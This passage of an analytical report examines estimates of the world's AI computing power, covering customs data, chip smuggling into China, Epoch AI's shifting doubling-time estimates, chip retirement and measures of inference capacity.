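Customs records come from governments, so they do not share the assumptions about prices and product mix that Epoch AI applies to Nvidia's accounts. But converting their dollar values into computing power still requires knowing which chips were shipped and what they cost, and customs codes describe broad classes of goods, not chip models. *Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026) used a language model to identify which detailed product codes in US trade data correspond to equipment for AI infrastructure. It also found that Mexico is a key market for both US imports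 and US exports of these products. Adding up every border crossing could therefore count some equipment twice, for instance when parts go to Mexico and return inside a server.

National shares are also a weak test of the world total. For example, if Epoch AI had undercounted Blackwell GPUs by 15% in every country, each country's share of them would be unchanged. The customs data are more useful for checking geography, such as whether the sales data assign too many chips to China. But they cannot settle the dispute over Huawei, because Ascend chips made and sold in China never cross a border as finished products.

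### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have moved many there. This smuggling affects estimates of China's share of computing power but not of the world total, because Nvidia records revenue when it sells a chip to the first buyer, wherever the chip ends up.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's. It combines two calculations:

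- The first starts from reported cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, which total about 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI reduces this to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raises it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumes that between 10 and 80% of diverted chips come to light. The median result is 530,000 H100e.
- The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, with anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 chips each. It then adds chips that bypass these sellers. The median result for 2024 and 2025 together is 700,000 H100e.

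Two cases make up nearly 90% of the reported computing power. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about 141,000 H100e. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Most of the allegations in Epoch AI's list remain unproven in court. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, also examined Megaspeed and other routes to China. It says its count is almost certainly too low, because it reviewed only six months of government records and included only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned.

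Customs records provide some separate evidence. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian trade statistics for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Chinese law does not ban the sale of these chips, so smugglers have more reason to hide shipments from Malaysian officials than from Chinese ones. At the Supermicro case's ratio of dollars to computing power, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median. It would buy less if the Chinese figures include the smugglers' markup, which can be 50 to 100%.

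Outside estimates of smuggling are somewhat lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, compared with Epoch AI's 169,000. For 2024 and 2025 together, an analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, estimated 378,000 chips, or 452,000 H100e, while Epoch AI estimated 466,000 chips, or 663,000 H100e. The gap is wider in computing power because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's calculation of resale follows the CNAS model. The estimates are therefore not fully independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are accurate.

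Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 9% of the world's stock, including smuggled chips. Without them, the share would be about 6%. The customs dataset's figure of about 10% is closer to the share with smuggled chips, although it probably covers a longer period. If the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 covered every Huawei Ascend chip made in 2025, the estimate for the world would fall by about 2%, but the estimate for China would fall by about a fifth.

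ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total computing power in two ways. The first adds up chips from every source, much as Epoch AI does. The second infers the total from the computing power needed to train and run China's AI models. Because the second method does not start from chip shipments, it could reveal errors common to chip counts, if its assumptions about the models are sound.

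## Why the doubling time has been ten, seven and nine months

Epoch AI has published three main estimates of how fast AI computing power is growing. It put the doubling time at ten months in February 2025, seven months in January 2026 and nine months in October 2026. The estimates cover different quantities, companies and years, so they don't necessarily show that growth sped up and then slowed.

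| Published | What is growing | Chips | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Stock, minus failed chips | Nvidia | Since 2019 | 2.3× | 10 months |
| January 2026 | Quarterly sales | Five designers | Since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| October 2026 | Quarterly sales | All tracked designers | Since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |

### Nvidia's stock since 2019

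For the February 2025 estimate, Epoch AI started from Nvidia's revenue, as it does now, but divided it among chip models differently, inferring the mix from more than 700 data centers. The data came from the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* also reports a nine-month doubling time, but it is for the performance of the leading supercomputers and is unrelated to the October 2026 figure.

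For each quarter, Epoch AI calculated the cost of the GPUs newly installed at the known sites, assuming that a GPU's price falls by 30% a year after launch. It then compared this with Nvidia's data center revenue, attributing 80% of that revenue to AI chips and allowing three months between sale and first operation. If the known sites installed $2 billion of GPUs in a quarter and Nvidia had earned $10 billion from GPUs, Epoch AI would multiply its count of each GPU model at the known sites by five. This assumes that the unknown sites bought the same mix of chips, which is a large assumption because they accounted for about 80% of the spending.

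After subtracting failed chips, Epoch AI estimated a stock of about 4 million H100e (90% interval: 3.6 to 4.7 million), of which Hopper chips made up 77%. It estimated that Google's TPUs had about 30% as much total computing power as Nvidia's chips in mid-2024. The January 2026 table implies about 18%, although it leaves out TPUs made before late 2022.

The January 2026 table supports the size of the Nvidia estimate. In that table, Nvidia's sales from 2022 through September 2024 total about 3.5 million H100e, and the February data add about 0.3 million from before 2022. If installation takes three months, roughly 3.8 million H100e were installed by the end of 2024, before subtracting chips that failed. So a disagreement about how many chips Nvidia had sold doesn't explain the gap between the ten-month and seven-month doubling times.

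The growth rate of 2.3 times a year also changed little when Epoch AI varied its assumptions. Assuming price declines of 10 to 40% a year gave 2.3 to 2.4, as did assuming installation delays of one to six months. Removing the largest site in each quarter gave 2.4. But using annual data gave 2.1, just outside the 90% interval of 2.2 to 2.5. Epoch AI calculated that interval by resampling its list of data centers 500 times, so it doesn't account for choices such as whether to use annual data.

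### One line through 2022 to 2025

For January 2026, Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly sales with a log-linear regression. The method takes the logarithm of each quarter's sales and draws the straight line that best fits the results:

ln(sales) = a + bt

where t is the time in years. Steady exponential growth would put all the points on this line, and the growth factor per year is e^b. Epoch AI found a factor of 3.3, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, or a doubling time of six to eight months.

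A straight line allows only one growth rate, but sales went through at least three phases. In 2022 they barely grew. In the January table, Nvidia's sales rise only from 71,000 H100e in the second quarter to 77,000 in the fourth. Then the H100 arrived, and total sales rose from 91,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 a year later, a factor of 5.9. From 2024 on, growth was much slower. The same regression on the seven quarters from early 2024 to September 2025 gives growth of about 2.7 times a year, or a doubling time of a little over eight months. Correcting the Trainium2 figures hardly changes this.

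Most of the apparent slowdown between January and October 2026 was already in the January data. Epoch AI's seven-month doubling time was an average that included the surge of 2023, and the later estimate left that year out of the trend.

The growth rate of 3.3 times a year is hard to reproduce from the January 28 version of the table. A regression that leaves out the unfinished last quarter of 2025 gives about 3.9 times a year. Treating that quarter as complete lowers the result to about 3.4, because sales then appear to fall sharply. Epoch AI does not explain how it handled the quarter, and it may have fitted the trend to an earlier version of the data.

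The late arrival of AMD, Amazon and Huawei in the data, by contrast, raises the growth estimate. Epoch AI thought the effect on growth was "likely minimal". Data for Nvidia and Google alone, excluding the unfinished quarter, give growth of 3.5 times a year instead of 3.9. This changes the doubling time by about half a month, which is small but not negligible. The published interval accounts for neither problem, because it reflects only how far the quarterly figures scatter around the fitted line.

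Epoch AI's January text adds some confusion by introducing the result as growth in "total available computing capacity". Readers would naturally take that to mean the stock, but the regression is on sales.

### Growth since 2024

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that quarterly sales had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. It attributes the faster growth in 2023 to demand for training and inference after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Starting the trend in 2024 also avoids the jump caused by new companies entering the data.

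There are signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant. With only about ten quarters of data, a few weak quarters can look like a change in the trend, and one strong quarter can hide a real change. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that Broadcom's doubling of TPU shipments in one quarter contributed to the 2.5.

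Epoch AI also suggests there may be a lull between generations of Nvidia chips. Nvidia had recently started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no revenue from it by the end of July. A new generation can raise sales in H100e even if customers spend no more. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's price ranges, an H100 cost about $28,000 in 2024, while a B200 cost about $14,700 per H100e, so switching to the B200 nearly doubled the computing power a dollar bought.

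The next switch, from the B200 to the B300, instead raised the price per H100e to about $17,000. Any slowdown in late 2025 and 2026 could come partly from customers paying for the B300's extra memory, which isn't counted in H100e. If Rubin chips bring a large gain in 8-bit speed per dollar, sales growth should pick up again as they replace Blackwells. Continued weak growth after that could no longer be explained by a temporary lull between chip generations.

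### Why the stock has grown faster than sales

The January 2026 table also shows how much the choice between stock and sales matters.

| | Sales in the quarter | Stock at the end of the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 1.36 million H100e | 4.98 million H100e |
| Q3 2025 | 3.89 million H100e | 16.54 million H100e |
| Growth | 2.9× | 3.3× |

Over the same year and in the same data, sales doubled about every eight months and the stock about every seven. The stock's growth happens to match the 3.3-fold annual growth that Epoch AI calculated from sales, so its January statement about total capacity was roughly right for that year.

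If sales always grew at the same rate, the stock would grow at that rate too. The stock grew faster because sales had grown faster in the past. After the surge of 2023, there were few chips from earlier years compared with the number sold each quarter, so new sales had a large effect on the total.

The table allows a check on this. The companies sold 3.9 million H100e in the 12 months to September 2024 and 11.6 million in the next 12 months, about 2.9 times as many. If annual sales had always grown 2.9 times a year, the stock in September 2024 would have been about 6 million H100e instead of 5 million. Adding 11.6 million would then have made the stock 2.9 times as large, matching the growth in sales.

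Some of the difference comes from gaps in the data. The table starts in 2022, so it omits roughly 0.3 million H100e of older Nvidia chips. Including them would lower the stock's growth from 3.3 to 3.2 times.

The stock's growth rate falls toward that of sales gradually, so a slowdown in sales growth shows up in the stock late and looks smaller than it is. If annual sales grew by a factor of 2.5 a year from September 2025 on, the stock would grow by a factor of about 2.7 in the first year and 2.6 in the second. But the stock is the right quantity for questions about how much computing power the world has, such as how many AI models it could run at once.

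### Retired chips

Epoch AI has changed how it treats chips that leave service. In 2025 it estimated that failures had removed 7% of the computing power, or 27% on pessimistic assumptions. It makes no deduction for lost chips in its current sales data.

The 2025 calculation assumed that GPUs last five years on average, with a standard deviation of a year and a half. Epoch AI chose five years as a midpoint between two very different findings. Ostrouchov and colleagues (2017) followed 18,688 GPUs in the Titan supercomputer for six years and found an average of 2.9 years between failures per GPU. Meta reported far fewer failures while training its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s. Epoch AI counted 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days, which works out as follows:

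16,384 GPUs × 54 days / 268 failures ≈ 3,300 days, or 9 years

The result depends on which problems count as GPU failures. Tom's Hardware lists 148 interruptions from GPU faults and 72 from the GPUs' memory, and counting only these 220 would raise the average to 11 years. In both studies, a failure could be something a repair or restart would fix, so Epoch AI treats the averages as lower bounds on how long a GPU lasts.

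Owners can also retire chips that still work, so failure rates alone don't determine how long chips stay in use. One B200 has the same rated power as three A100s, 1,200 watts, but provides 2.53 H100e of computing power compared with their combined 0.95. A company that cannot get more electricity could therefore gain a lot by replacing its A100s, even if they might run for years longer.

Fast growth makes this dispute less important. If the stock has grown by a factor of g every year, then L years ago it was g^L times smaller than it is today. The share of today's stock that is more than L years old is therefore

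share older than L years = g^(−L)

| Growth per year | Older than 3 years | Older than 4 years | Older than 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3× | 2.8% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 2.5× | 6.4% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| 1.5× | 30% | 20% | 9% |

If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, retiring every chip after four years would remove only 2.6% of it. In September 2025, chips sold more than three years earlier, including Nvidia chips from before 2022, made up about 3% of the stock. Ignoring retirements is reasonable at this growth rate, since the errors in chip prices are much larger.

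Steady retirements also leave the growth rate unchanged, because they remove the same share of the stock every year. This helps explain why Epoch AI estimated growth of 2.3 times a year whether it assumed an average life of three years or nine. The assumption had more effect on the estimated stock, which was about 3 million H100e with the shorter life and 4 million with the longer one.

If growth slowed to 1.5 times a year for long enough, a fifth of all chips delivered would be more than four years old. The total would then overstate the computing power in use by a quarter if chips lasted four years, but by less than a tenth if they lasted six. It would also overstate growth during the slowdown, because large numbers of chips from the boom years would reach the end of their lives while fewer new ones replaced them.

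### A different unit for inference

All these growth rates are in H100e, which leave out the memory limits that often matter most for inference.

A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers learned in training) takes up 100 gigabytes. To produce each token, a word or piece of a word, the chip has to read all the parameters and perform about two operations with each one. An Nvidia H200 can read 4.8 terabytes per second, so reading takes about 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 0.1 milliseconds at the chip's peak 8-bit speed. With a single user, the chip's arithmetic units would therefore be idle more than 99% of the time.

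Serving many users together helps because the chip can read the parameters once and use them for everyone. But the chip also has to store and read a separate record of the text processed so far for each user. These records can become very long for AI agents, which work through many steps and may read large amounts of code or text. An H100's memory would be too small to hold even this model's parameters.

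Companies spread larger AI models over many chips, which have to exchange results for every token and sit idle when the links between them are slow. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models the combined limits of arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and communication delays. It searches for the division of work among chips and the number of requests to process together that give the fastest output at each cost per token. A chip's inference speed therefore depends on the AI model, the number of users and how quickly they want answers.

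In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index to capture more of these differences. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) bases the index on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, so chips with the same H100e value can score differently.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li then combined the index with the chip sales data. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. At those rates, agent capacity would double every five and a half months and 8-bit computing power about every nine. Agent capacity per H100e rose by almost 80% (4.6 ÷ 2.6), so the chips in the total had become much better suited to running agents.

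One year that included a change of chip generation is not enough to establish a trend. The index also measures agent workloads here, and the gap could be smaller for tasks with short inputs or for training, where arithmetic matters more. But for a company that mainly runs agents, the amount of work the world's chips can do has grown considerably faster than H100e.
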